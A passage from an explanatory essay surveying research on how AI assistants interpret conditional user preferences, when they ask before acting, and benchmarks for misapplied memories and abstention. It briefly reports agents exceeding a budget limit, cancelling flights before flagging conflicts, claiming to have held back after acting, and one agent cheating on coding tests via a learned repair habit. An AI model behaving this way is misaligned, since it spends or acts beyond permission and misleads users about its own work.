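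*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how its models should behave, acknowledges several of these advantages. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. Anthropic thinks they make most sense where errors would be serious or where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough. But it generally prefers judgment, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly where they don't serve their purpose.

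The usual reply to the literalist is that refusing also has consequences. Without the flour there may be no birthday cake, and the friend presumably cares more about the cake than about a cent. This reply is strong if the friend hears about the problem only when the shopper comes home, but much weaker if the shopper can send a message from the store.

Another reply is that following the user's words literally protects trust only when those words limit what the assistant may do. "An umbrella if it's raining" sets no such limit. An assistant that recommends a raincoat in a gale departs from the words without doing anything unauthorized with the user's money or accounts. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better when an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many people, but they defend flexibility for cases like theirs, where the consequences fall on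 the people dealing with the model.

It therefore seems best to treat limits on spending, sending, deleting and sharing as firm until the user agrees to an exception, and to treat other wishes as having exceptions the user hasn't stated. Khan's prompt separates the two differently. In one scenario, a laptop costs $1,501.50 and the approved budget is $1,500. GPT-4o described the budget as strict in the first step, then classified it as a soft guideline in the second because going over by $1.50 would do little harm. The small size of the excess doesn't establish that the employer would allow it.

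### Asking at the time

Under the published guidelines of both OpenAI and Anthropic, a model should fill in some of what users leave out and ask about the rest. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

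In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents, which its *Model Release Notes* summarize. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including what the agent may do and what that may cost. It should prefer reversible approaches, and minimize and disclose irreversible actions. OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to these principles.

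Anthropic wants its model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word could be too literal. Someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. The model should also respect unstated standards, such as staying in the programming language the user is already using. It shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

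Anthropic also says that if a user asks the model to fix one bug and it finds others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. A personal assistant could do the same in an unforeseen case. If it's moving a dentist appointment and sees that the new time clashes with a school play, it can mention the clash without moving anything else.

The two companies' tests for when to ask can give different answers. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that "clean up my desktop" means putting the files into folders. The request is hardly ambiguous, but if the assistant is about to delete files, the decision to ask depends almost entirely on the remaining 5%. OpenAI's test is based on which actions depend on an assumption, and the deletion does. This test is also closer to the decision-theoretic rule that an observation has value only if it could change the choice.

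Some products require the assistant to ask before it takes certain actions. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay for things. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the user first reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. In the flour example, the friend would see the $10.01 total and could approve the exception, so the assistant would never have to guess. But the review shows only what the assistant has chosen to buy. If the assistant had given up because of the limit, the friend would have nothing to approve, so an assistant also needs to report when it abandons a task because of a rule.

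A question is easy to answer when it includes the case and the proposed action, as in "The flour is $10.01. Shall I buy it?" Deciding what to do is harder when the user doesn't reply. The assistant can often take a step that keeps both options open, such as reserving a room with free cancellation. When it can't, it has to rely on its own judgment or on something the user told it earlier.

### Asking in advance

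Some preferences matter only when the user isn't there to state them. A user who avoids loud, crowded events might never mention this, and the assistant could accept an invitation to one while the user is on a plane. The assistant could have asked weeks earlier, while handling another invitation, but it didn't need to know the preference for that task.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ATRBench (ATR stands for "ask to remember"). It has 20 simulated users with 284 hidden standing rules, about 14 each. The agent first helps each user with about 28 everyday tasks, during which it may ask anything. The user never volunteers a rule but states it if the agent asks a matching question. The user then goes offline, and the agent faces one new task for each rule. Only its first relevant decision counts, because nobody is there to correct a mistake.

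Wu and colleagues ran eight models under four conditions:

| Condition | Later tasks handled correctly, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 15.0% to 23.7% |
| Told that it may ask about standing rules | 13.3% to 32.0% |
| Told to ask one such question per session | 18.2% to 32.1% |
| Given the relevant rule | 82.5% to 96.7% |

Giving a model the rule raised its accuracy by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points compared with giving it no special instructions. Prompting it to ask closed at most 15.5% of that gap. Wu and colleagues kept only tasks in which an agent that didn't know the rule would tend to do the wrong thing, so the low scores in the first row don't mean that assistants get most errands wrong.

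Most models rarely asked about standing rules, even when told they could. Six of the eight asked at most 0.14 such questions per session, or about one every seven sessions. When instructed to ask every time, seven of the eight did, but only 6.0% to 10.4% of their questions matched a hidden rule. A user would have answered about 28 questions for the agent to learn roughly two of the 14 rules. The models had less trouble storing and using the answers. The four that learned a meaningful number of rules when asking was optional correctly applied 78.4% to 100% of the rules they learned.

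Guessing which questions will matter is hard for anyone, and an agent that has to ask can't be expected to match one that is given the answers. Wu and colleagues didn't plant clues to the rules in the everyday tasks. For 72.2% of the rules, at least one of these tasks involved the same kind of action, such as replying to an invitation, but for the rest, none did. The rules also never changed or conflicted, unlike those of many real users. Wu and colleagues warn that an agent trained to do well on such a test might ask intrusive questions and keep the answers longer than users expect.

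The problem is easier if the assistant knows what kinds of decisions are coming. CLIPR, the system in Hyk and Saisubramanian's (2026) *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, starts from about ten sample requests with several acceptable answers each. It looks for features on which the answers differ, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks the user about them. After at most ten questions, it writes a short list of rules in plain language to apply to later requests.

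Averaged over four models, CLIPR chose the option the simulated user wanted in 83.3% of kitchen tasks, compared with 50.3% for models that had no information about the user. A rival method that asks similar questions but keeps the transcript instead of writing rules reached 64.0%. CLIPR also did best on two other sets of tasks, although it put household objects where the user wanted them only 47.8% of the time. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of familiar kitchen tasks, compared with 69.5% for the transcript method. The two were close on unfamiliar tasks, with 87.3% for CLIPR and 85.3% for the transcript method.

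Turning a preference into a written rule can drop or change its conditions. In an excerpt from the study with people, CLIPR asks whether the participant prefers a cold or hot drink with a meal, and the participant answers, "Cold, always." CLIPR then writes the rule "Always serve drinks cold", which leaves out meals. The participant also wants to avoid caffeine after 2 p.m., but CLIPR writes a rule against caffeine "after lunch". An assistant that followed these rules would serve iced coffee on a winter morning and refuse coffee at 1 p.m. to someone who had lunch at noon.

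Even so, 29 of the 30 participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. People who read "Always serve drinks cold" just after a conversation about meals may well supply the missing condition themselves. Reading a rule back to the user is therefore a weak check. The assistant would learn more by asking about a case that the rule covers but the conversation didn't, such as "So iced coffee at breakfast too?"

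To correct its rules, CLIPR tracks how often the user accepts its decisions. If the rate falls unusually far, it can ask another question and propose a revision. It adopts the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, CLIPR adopted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions. But this process can't detect a mistake about a situation that hasn't come up yet, so the rule about cold drinks would stay in place until the first cold morning.

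The method also assumes that users judge every decision and that their preferences stay the same. Hyk and Saisubramanian leave more complex conditional preferences to future work, and a preference like "an umbrella if it's raining, unless I'm driving" may be among them. Anthropic wants its model to respect some standards that users take for granted and so might not mention even if asked about their goals. Better questions asked in advance would not solve this, so the assistant has to use its judgment to identify those standards.

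### Choosing between judging and asking

Before weighing the downsides, the assistant should check whether it has permission. If acting on its best guess would exceed a limit on spending, sending, deleting or sharing, it should ask first. If nobody answers, it should not act and should report that it didn't. In the case of the $10.01 flour, it should message the friend.

Within its permissions, the assistant can compare the expected loss from a wrong guess with the burden of asking. Let q be the chance that the guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and k the burden of asking, including any delay. The assistant should act on its judgment if q × L is less than k. If it can undo the action, L is only the effort and expense of undoing it, plus any harm done in the meantime.

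The following numbers are invented, and their unit is the burden of one brief interruption. In the hotel cases, the user's usual hotel is full and the assistant has found a similar one within the budget.

| Case | q | L | q × L | k | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a raincoat in a gale | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | Judge |
| Book the other hotel, free cancellation | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | Judge, then tell the user |
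| Book the other hotel, no refund | 20% | 100 | 20 | 1 | Ask |

The two hotel bookings differ only in whether the assistant can undo them, and that difference decides whether it should ask. If the user is asleep, the penalty for waking them with a question might be 30, and the formula would then favor booking the nonrefundable room without asking. But if the room is likely to still be available at breakfast, the assistant can wait and ask then, when the penalty is about 1.

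Wu and colleagues define the value of an asking policy as its expected usefulness on future tasks minus the cost of the questions, so a question asked in advance is worthwhile only if it helps enough with later tasks. Suppose that a question costs 0.5 when the user is already talking to the assistant, and that one question in ten uncovers a useful rule, which is close to the best rate in ATRBench for models that had to ask every time. Each useful rule then costs 5 on average. If the rule saves 0.4 each time it applies, as it might with the refundable hotel, it has to apply 13 times to make up for the questions. If it prevents a loss of 20, it only has to apply once.

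The best time to ask such questions is probably when the user hands over a new kind of job. The coming decisions are known by then, as they are in CLIPR, so an assistant about to take over restaurant bookings can ask about allergies before window tables. A question asked during one task can also help with later tasks. After the user approves the other hotel, the assistant can add, "Should I do the same whenever your usual hotel is full?"

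The least certain number is q. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models did little better than chance at predicting when people would allow someone to break a rule. Those models are old, but an assistant still shouldn't trust its own confidence without a record to support it. It could start by asking and keep a separate record of the answers for each kind of decision. Even twenty approvals in a row would be compatible, at the 95% level, with an error rate of up to about 14%. That is low enough to book the refundable hotel without asking, but the expected loss on the nonrefundable one could be 14 times the cost of a question.

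## Keeping stored preferences out of tasks where they do not belong

An assistant can also go wrong by applying a preference to a task it was never meant for. A user may like jokes, emojis and playful language in everyday chat, but *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these belong in a letter asking a court clerk for more time to file.

The user who said "I like jokes" left a condition unspoken, something like "when we're chatting". If the assistant saves the preference as "Use jokes", it loses that condition. In Boutilier's notation, the user meant I(B|A), but the assistant stored only B. To decide whether a stored preference applies, the assistant has to recover A and check whether it holds in the current task.

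Putting more specific wishes first doesn't help here, because hardly anyone would think to state "no jokes in letters to a court".

Lu and colleagues built their pairs of situations by varying unspoken conditions: the user's company, the occasion, the time available, the person the task is for, the user's role, the resources at hand, and the user's physical and emotional state. The topic alone is a poor guide to whether a preference applies, because the packing list for the user's parent involves umbrellas as much as the morning reminder does. When Lu and colleagues had a classifier judge each preference against the wording of the request, it marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs, although the preference belonged in only one.

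### Two errors

An assistant can apply a preference that doesn't fit or leave out one that does, and Yoon and colleagues measure the two separately. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that show up in a model's replies, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable preferences that do. Neither rate means much alone, because a model can get a perfect misapplication rate of 0% by ignoring its memory, or a perfect application rate of 100% by using everything it remembers. If a model's two rates are equal, it is as likely to use a preference that doesn't fit as one that does.

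*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) argues that leaving out a preference merely makes a reply less helpful, while applying one wrongly can show inappropriate or sensitive content to people the user never meant to see it. That is true of a preference about jokes, but if the assistant forgets Sam's peanut allergy, Sam could end up in hospital. Omissions are also common. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they often recalled a preference accurately but failed to act on it, especially in matters of health and emotion. Telling an assistant to use its memory sparingly would therefore reduce wrongly applied preferences but increase omissions.

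### Conditions the user states and conditions the assistant must infer

Researchers were studying this problem before assistants kept memories for months. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (Moghe, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLSI, a set of more than 2,400 dialogues about tasks such as booking flights and finding events. Each dialogue comes with a profile of the user's standing instructions, about ten on average, of which about two matter to the request. The model has to pick those out and then write the correct commands to a booking or search service.

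One instruction can make another relevant. A user in NLSI wants American Airlines when looking for a flight, and economy class when flying American Airlines. If the user asks for a flight without naming an airline, the economy-class instruction applies only because of the airline instruction.

With the best method, GPT-4 picked exactly the right instructions in 68.5% of cases and wrote fully correct commands in 46%. When Moghe and colleagues supplied the right instructions, it still wrote fully correct commands in only 58.5% of cases, so much of the difficulty lay in writing the commands. Selection mattered more when an instruction conflicted with the user's latest request, which the assistant should follow instead. In these cases, GPT-4 wrote correct commands at most 35% of the time when it had the whole profile, and 70.2% of the time when it had only the right instructions.

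NLSI makes it fairly easy for a model to tell which preferences apply. Its instructions usually state when they apply, as in "If I'm looking for a flight", and the irrelevant ones come from unrelated areas of life, so a model can often choose correctly by matching topics. The profile contains nothing like "Use jokes", which names no condition or topic.

In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed that help by hiding the preferences in earlier conversations. In their example, a researcher asking for help with a paper wants to emphasize classical methods when the coauthor is Dr. Chen, because the two have disagreed before, but computational methods when the coauthor is Dr. Park. The researcher never states this as a rule, but reveals it by correcting the assistant's drafts until one is right.

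CUPID has 756 such histories from simulated users, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request that names the relevant person, place or tool. Kim and colleagues tested how well ten models inferred which preference applied. They measured precision, the share of what a model inferred that matched what the user wanted, and recall, the share of what the user wanted that the model inferred. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. When it saw only the conversations with the matching context, precision rose to 69.6% and recall to 84.5%. Much of its difficulty was therefore in finding the right conversations.

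Kim and colleagues examined 50 of the worst inferences from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 took the preference from the wrong context in 86% of them. Llama 3.1 405B did so in 40%, and in another 50% it relied almost entirely on the request itself.

Most models did best when the user's preference had changed over time, even though this ought to be harder. Kim and colleagues think this is because models favor recent conversations, and after a change the relevant ones tend to come last. An assistant with this bias would adapt well to a user who changes their mind. But if the user had just finished a paper with Dr. Park, it might emphasize computational methods in the next one, with Dr. Chen.

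### Benchmarks that reward leaving a preference out

In CUPID, some preference always applies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that also includes requests for which the assistant should use no preference. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. The assistant searches its memory, finds this preference because it and the request are both about music, and recommends fast tracks.

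For each preference, a model has to decide whether to ignore it, let it support the reply, or let it dominate the reply. When the right choice was to ignore a single preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. Four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though the prompt told them to judge whether each memory applied. When a preference should dominate, three of the four were right at least 82% of the time. With several preferences at once, people handled all of them correctly for 73% of requests, and no model did so for more than 6%.

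Four models are too few to establish Feng and colleagues' claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 was right less often than DeepSeek-V3 (12% compared with 38%), which fits the claim, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right least often (6%), which contradicts it.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the wording of the request as evidence of what the user wants. It relies on Bayes' rule:

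P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

In words, an intent is likely if it is plausible for this user and if someone with that intent would have phrased the request this way. The method works in four steps:

1. The model lists the possible intents, such as "calm music" and "music with a strong rhythm, even at bedtime".
2. For each one, it imagines how the user would have asked, and ranks the intents by how close that is to the actual request.
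3. It ranks them again by how plausible they are for this user, whatever the request.
4. It adds the two ranks and picks the intent with the lowest total.

Someone who wanted pounding drums at bedtime would probably have said so, so calm music is the better guess. In cases that a commercial assistant had got wrong, the method handled 83.4% of the preferences correctly, compared with 54.8% for a model without it. On RPEval itself, the method got every preference right for only 24% of requests.

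The method has a weakness that will probably grow as people get used to their assistants, because a user who knows that the assistant remembers their tastes has less reason to repeat them. If the user doesn't mention rhythm, they may not want it tonight, or they may assume the assistant will include it.

BenchPreS, a benchmark by Yoon and colleagues, covers formal messages such as a letter to a tax official about a discrepancy. It combines 39 pairs of recipient and task with ten invented users. Each user's memory holds about 150 items, five of which are writing preferences, such as a humorous tone or bold formatting. Three annotators judged whether each preference suited each message, and Yoon and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed, so the models' mistakes are on cases that people find clear.

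The table shows results for the four largest of the ten models tested. The selective prompt is an instruction to include suitable preferences and leave out the others.

| Model | Misapplied, usual prompt | Rightly applied, usual prompt | Misapplied, selective prompt | Rightly applied, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
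| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

With the usual prompt, Gemini 3 Pro was almost as likely to use an unsuitable preference as a suitable one. In one loan application, a model greeted the bank officer with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Adding preferences to memory also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's average score for how fully its messages did what the user had asked, from 4.86 to 3.75 on a five-point scale.

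All ten models could list the user's preferences without a mistake, so forgetting isn't the cause. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models apply preferences more or less often overall instead of choosing among them. This describes Mistral 7B, which misapplied the fewest preferences (38.5%) but used only half of those it should have. It fits the models in the table less well, because they applied suitable preferences about equally often while their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. Some were therefore much more selective than others.

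The selective prompt reduced misapplication in every case and lowered the rate of correctly applied preferences by at most four percentage points. If one paragraph of instructions can do that, the models must already have been able to identify, to some extent, which preferences didn't fit.

### Knowing, deciding and writing

Jang and colleagues looked for the step at which models fail to keep a stored preference out of a task where it doesn't belong. To leave a joke out of a letter, a model has to identify the joke as out of place, decide to omit it, and then write the letter without it. They tested these steps separately in four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, using BenchPreS and an English translation of part of RPEval.

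Each model first labeled every preference "Apply" or "Suppress" without writing a reply, and separately wrote replies without labeling the preferences. GPT-5.4 rated the replies from 0 to 10 for leakage, meaning how far a reply reflects preferences it should have left out. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, correctly labeled 99% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS, yet its replies to the same requests scored 9.44 for leakage. The other three models labeled 79% to 91% of the unsuitable preferences correctly, and their replies scored between 9.04 and 9.51.

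Jang and colleagues tested whether the models stop distinguishing suitable preferences from unsuitable ones once they have a reply to write. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict something from the numbers inside a model, in this case whether the preference the model has just read suits the task. They trained the probes while the models were labeling and tested them while the models were preparing to write. Given one suitable and one unsuitable preference picked at random, probes in the middle and later layers of Ministral-3-14B ranked the two correctly 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The probes couldn't have succeeded by memorizing, because no preference appeared in both training and testing, and probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

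So the information is still there when the model starts to write. But a probe can't show that the model uses it, and Jang and colleagues found that the model often answered wrongly even when the probe was confident.

Next they had the models label the preferences and then reply in the same response, which shows what each model decided before replying. The labels became less accurate, mostly for unsuitable preferences. In BenchPreS, Ministral-3-8B labeled 84% of these correctly when it only had to label, but 19% when it also had to reply. The replies mostly followed the labels. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, wrong labels that the reply followed outnumbered correct labels that it didn't follow. Jang and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to how the models decide which preferences apply.

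This explains Ministral-3-8B's leakage better than Gemma's. When Gemma had to label each preference before replying, it labeled 90% of the unsuitable ones correctly, and its leakage score fell from 9.44 to 1.83. Bad decisions therefore can't account for most of Gemma's original leakage. An ordinary reply contains no labels, so Gemma may not have been deciding whether each preference applied until the prompt made it do so.

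More reasoning alone doesn't seem to reduce leakage. When Jang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of another open model, GPT-OSS-20B, from low to high, its leakage score on BenchPreS went from 8.04 to 8.06.

### A lean toward applying

Labels could get worse for two reasons. The model may have become less able to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, or it may tell them apart as well as before but choose "Apply" too readily. The second problem should be easier to fix, by raising the threshold for choosing "Apply".

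To find out which it was, Jang and colleagues read off the probabilities the model gave to the two labels and computed a score for each preference:

score = log P(Apply) − log P(Suppress)

A positive score means "Apply". They compared three prompts that all asked for labels. One asked for nothing else, one asked the model to write "Task completed." afterwards, and one asked it to write the reply afterwards. They took the scores before the model had written any reply, so only the instruction to write one could cause a difference.

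On BenchPreS, the instruction to reply raised Ministral-3-8B's average score by about 3.0, while the instruction to write "Task completed." raised it by only 0.1. A rise of 3 multiplies the odds of "Apply" by about 20, so odds of ten to one against applying a preference become two to one in favor. The instruction to reply raised the scores of all four models on all three datasets, though in one case by only 0.3.

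The threshold was wrong, but the models could still tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. Scores for both kinds rose together, so the suitable ones still tended to score higher, and the measured change in the models' ability to distinguish them stayed within or very close to the margin of error.

### The one-number correction

If every score is too high by about the same amount, subtracting that amount can correct the scores. Jang and colleagues estimated this average shift for each model and dataset on a fifth of the cases, then subtracted it before the model chose each label. With a shift of 3, a preference that scores 0.7 drops to −2.3, and its label changes from "Apply" to "Suppress".

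Ministral-3-8B then labeled 71% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS correctly, up from 15% without the correction. The gains were smaller on the part of RPEval that states preferences outright:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences labeled correctly | Suitable preferences labeled correctly | Leakage score of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 55% → 70% | 66% → 63% | 5.37 → 4.94 |
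| Ministral-3-14B | 66% → 76% | 89% → 84% | 5.05 → 4.72 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73% → 79% | 98% → 95% | 5.37 → 5.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75% → 75% | 99% → 99% | 4.68 → 4.68 |

Subtracting a number from every score also pushes some suitable preferences below zero, so the model leaves out a few that it should have used, as the middle column shows. A loss of three to five percentage points may be acceptable for preferences about jokes but would be terrible for allergies, and the method subtracts the same number for both. As with the umbrella, the right threshold depends on how bad each error would be. The replies themselves also improved only modestly, with leakage falling by less than half a point.

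Jang and colleagues had more success with a simpler method. They had the model label the preferences in a separate call, then put those labels into the prompt for the reply. Gemma's leakage score on BenchPreS fell from 9.44 to 1.06, and its replies reflected the suitable preferences as well as before. The other three models scored between 1.84 and 3.32. Developers can use this method with any model because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. It worked less well when the models had to infer preferences from earlier conversations, where leakage scores stayed between 4.93 and 6.22.

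### Larger models and real actions

All four models are small by current standards, and Jang and colleagues could read their scores only because the models are open. Lu and colleagues found a similar gap in leading closed models. When choosing among four replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the one that followed an unsuitable preference only 11.5% of the time. When it wrote its own replies, it used the preference in both situations in 88.7% of the scored pairs. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market counter with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude picked the reply that recommended the urn, but its own reply began "Skip the urn" and suggested getting coffee later at another shop. Lu and colleagues couldn't look inside the model, so the cause may differ from the shift that Jang and colleagues measured.

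The study also covers only written replies. A user can delete a joke from a draft, but may not find out about a wrong booking until it's too late to cancel. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent acts, it must be clear which tasks, tools and periods a preference covers, and whether the preference is advice or something the agent carries out by default.

Li and colleagues tested agents that act through tools for four simulated users over four months. The agents had to learn how each user wanted them to behave at work and in private life, such as whether to ask before acting. Keeping notes in a file raised the share of correct choices from 49.6% to 59.2%, where guessing would give 45.2%. But when a user wanted different things at work and at home, agents with the file got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. In one case,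 a user asked for one task at a time in a private conversation. The agent saved this preference under a general heading and applied it at work too, where the user wanted something else. With every kind of memory, the agents also chose correctly less often when a preference concerned their actions than when it concerned their wording.

Habits, like preferences, can carry over into tasks where they do not belong. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent learned a procedure for repairing tests during harmless sessions, and that procedure led it to cheat on later coding tasks.

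The agents almost always chose the right setting when Li and colleagues told them which one applied. They had more trouble working out where a preference belonged, and an assistant can make that easier by saving each preference with its condition. *HabitusMem* does this by recording what is true of the user, where it applies and whether it is still true. It also keeps preferences the user has withdrawn and marks them as withdrawn. In one of its test cases, three of the possible answers rephrase a withdrawn preference, and the agent can use that mark to reject them.

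The assistant should probably ask about the condition when the user first mentions the preference. If the user says "I like jokes", the assistant can ask, "In our chats, or also when I write to other people for you?" It could then check the answer in a separate step before each letter, as in the method that worked for Gemma. Jang and colleagues didn't try that method on bookings or payments, so we don't yet know whether it also keeps unsuitable preferences out of an agent's actions.

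## Testing whether an assistant gets it right

An assistant that reminds its user to take an umbrella on a wet morning may be following the user's wishes, or it may send the same reminder every day. We can't tell which from one case. We have to change one fact at a time and see whether the assistant's behavior changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

### One morning with six changes

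Suppose a user wants a reminder to take an umbrella if it's raining, no reminder if they're driving, and a suggestion to wear a raincoat if they can't take the umbrella. In the starting case, it's raining, the user is about to walk to work, and the umbrella is in the cupboard, so the assistant should send the reminder. If it doesn't, it may be treating the umbrella's location as fixed, even though a reminder could prompt the user to get it.

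The table below applies the theory, mainly Boutilier's, to this morning. It isn't an existing benchmark. The last row uses a flight because it shows two separate wishes more clearly.

| Change | New case | Right behavior | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | A parcel is due today | Send the same reminder | Any new fact counts as an exception |
| A more specific exception | The user is driving | Send no reminder | The general wish applies without a search for exceptions |
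| A likely but unconfirmed condition | No rain yet, a 70% chance of it, and no way to learn more | Send the reminder | The assistant waits for certainty, or takes "raining" to mean "raining at this moment" |
| An unknown but checkable condition | The assistant has no forecast but can look one up | Look it up, then decide | The assistant guesses |
| An impossible act | The umbrella is at the office | Suggest the raincoat | The assistant has a rule but no ranking to fall back on |
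| One of two wishes out of reach | The user wants an aisle seat and a vegetarian meal, and only the aisle seats have run out | Book another seat with the meal | One failed wish switches off the others, as in System Z |

The tester should decide the right answers before the test, preferably by asking the user. The right answer for the 70% row depends on how much the user minds getting wet. If they barely mind, the assistant could be right to say nothing.

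An assistant that sends the reminder every morning would pass the starting case and the rows about the parcel and the likely rain. Each of these therefore needs a paired case in which the assistant should stay silent, such as a morning with a 5% chance of rain or a dry morning with a parcel due. The checkable case also needs two versions, one with rain forecast and one with dry weather forecast. The assistant should get credit for a pair only if it handles both cases correctly.

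Each case also needs several runs, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. An assistant that gets a case wrong one time in five has about a 50% chance of getting it right three times in a row, but only an 11% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. Each run should start from the same stored memory, or the assistant may copy what it did last time. Rewording the user's sentences between runs also helps, since the assistant may handle "if it's raining" well and "if it's wet out" badly.

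Testers can add pairs for permission and applicability in the same way. For permission, the two versions can differ in whether the assistant is allowed to spend money on a taxi. For applicability, RPEval and BenchPreS already provide cases with agreed answers.

### When to act and when to hold back

The existing benchmark closest to this design is *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has one version in which the agent should do what the user asks and another in which it should hold back by refusing or asking a question. The versions differ in one detail of the request, the data or the tools. In one pair, the user asks whether there is a nonstop flight after 6 p.m. One version limits the search to flights with no stops, while the other limits it to flights with at least one stop, so the request contradicts itself.

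An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25%. About half of the pairs involve changing something, such as a booking. For these, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether its final message amounts to acting or holding back. The other pairs involve only giving information, so the result depends on the final message alone.

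There are eight scenarios. The last column averages the results of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Reason to hold back | Example | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record", without naming the patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | A nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% |
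| High stakes | Posting the user's salary in the company's Slack channel | 36% |
| Missing tool | A request for a Slack message when the agent has only email | 67% |
| Tool failure | A necessary tool returns an error every time, and nothing can replace it | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 p.m. and the calendar says 3 p.m. | 28% |
| Risk found along the way | Files in a folder the user wants cleaned up are marked "do not delete" | 55% |

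Models did best when they lacked a tool and worst when two sources disagreed. The second result is a bad sign for conditional preferences, because an assistant often has to judge a condition such as "if my sister's coming" from calendars and messages that may contradict each other.

The next table gives the best model from each of seven developers. The second column covers only pairs in which the model handled the "act" version correctly, and gives the share in which it also held back when it should have.

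| Model | Pairs passed | Held back, given that it could do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 59.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 50.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 53.2% |

These models all date from May 2026 or earlier. Their successors may do better, though newer models didn't always do better in this test. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed only 36.9% of pairs, fewer than the older V3.2.

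On average, the models handled 80.6% of the "act" versions correctly and 59.1% of the "hold back" versions. The two leaders had almost the same combined score but different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 90.5% of the "act" versions and 65.4% of the "hold back" versions, while Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 76.5% and 79.0%. A user who mostly delegates harmless errands might prefer Gemini, and one who lets the assistant send money might prefer Claude.

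An agent should be more willing to refuse or ask the user when a mistake would change something than when it would only produce a wrong report. Liu and colleagues found that the models hardly made this distinction, refusing or asking in 63.0% of the tasks that involved a change and 62.0% of those that asked for information.

Failures to hold back also differ in how much harm they do. In 19.7% of the "hold back" runs, the agent neither stopped nor objected. In another 17.8%, it took no critical action but didn't clearly say it was holding back, which leaves a user waiting for a booking the agent isn't making. In 2.6%, it acted and then wrote as though it had held back. For example, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

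Some reasons to hold back appear only once the agent has started work. In 74% of the cases where the agent wrongly went ahead despite such a reason, it had already received the relevant information from a tool, so better access to information wouldn't have prevented the failure.

AgentAbstain covers only part of the umbrella test. Its changed versions always call for holding back, but an assistant whose user has left the umbrella at the office should suggest the raincoat instead. The benchmark also has no pairs in which an irrelevant fact should change nothing, and it doesn't test whether one wish still applies when another fails.

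### Instructions with an "if" in them

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested conditional instructions directly. Its 707 test cases combine user requests with the instructions that developers wrote for 50 real agents, including the coding tool Cursor. The cases average 1,723 words and contain about 12 constraints each, or requirements on the response. Some constraints are conditional, such as a rule to include the keyword "paper" if the output exceeds 100 words.

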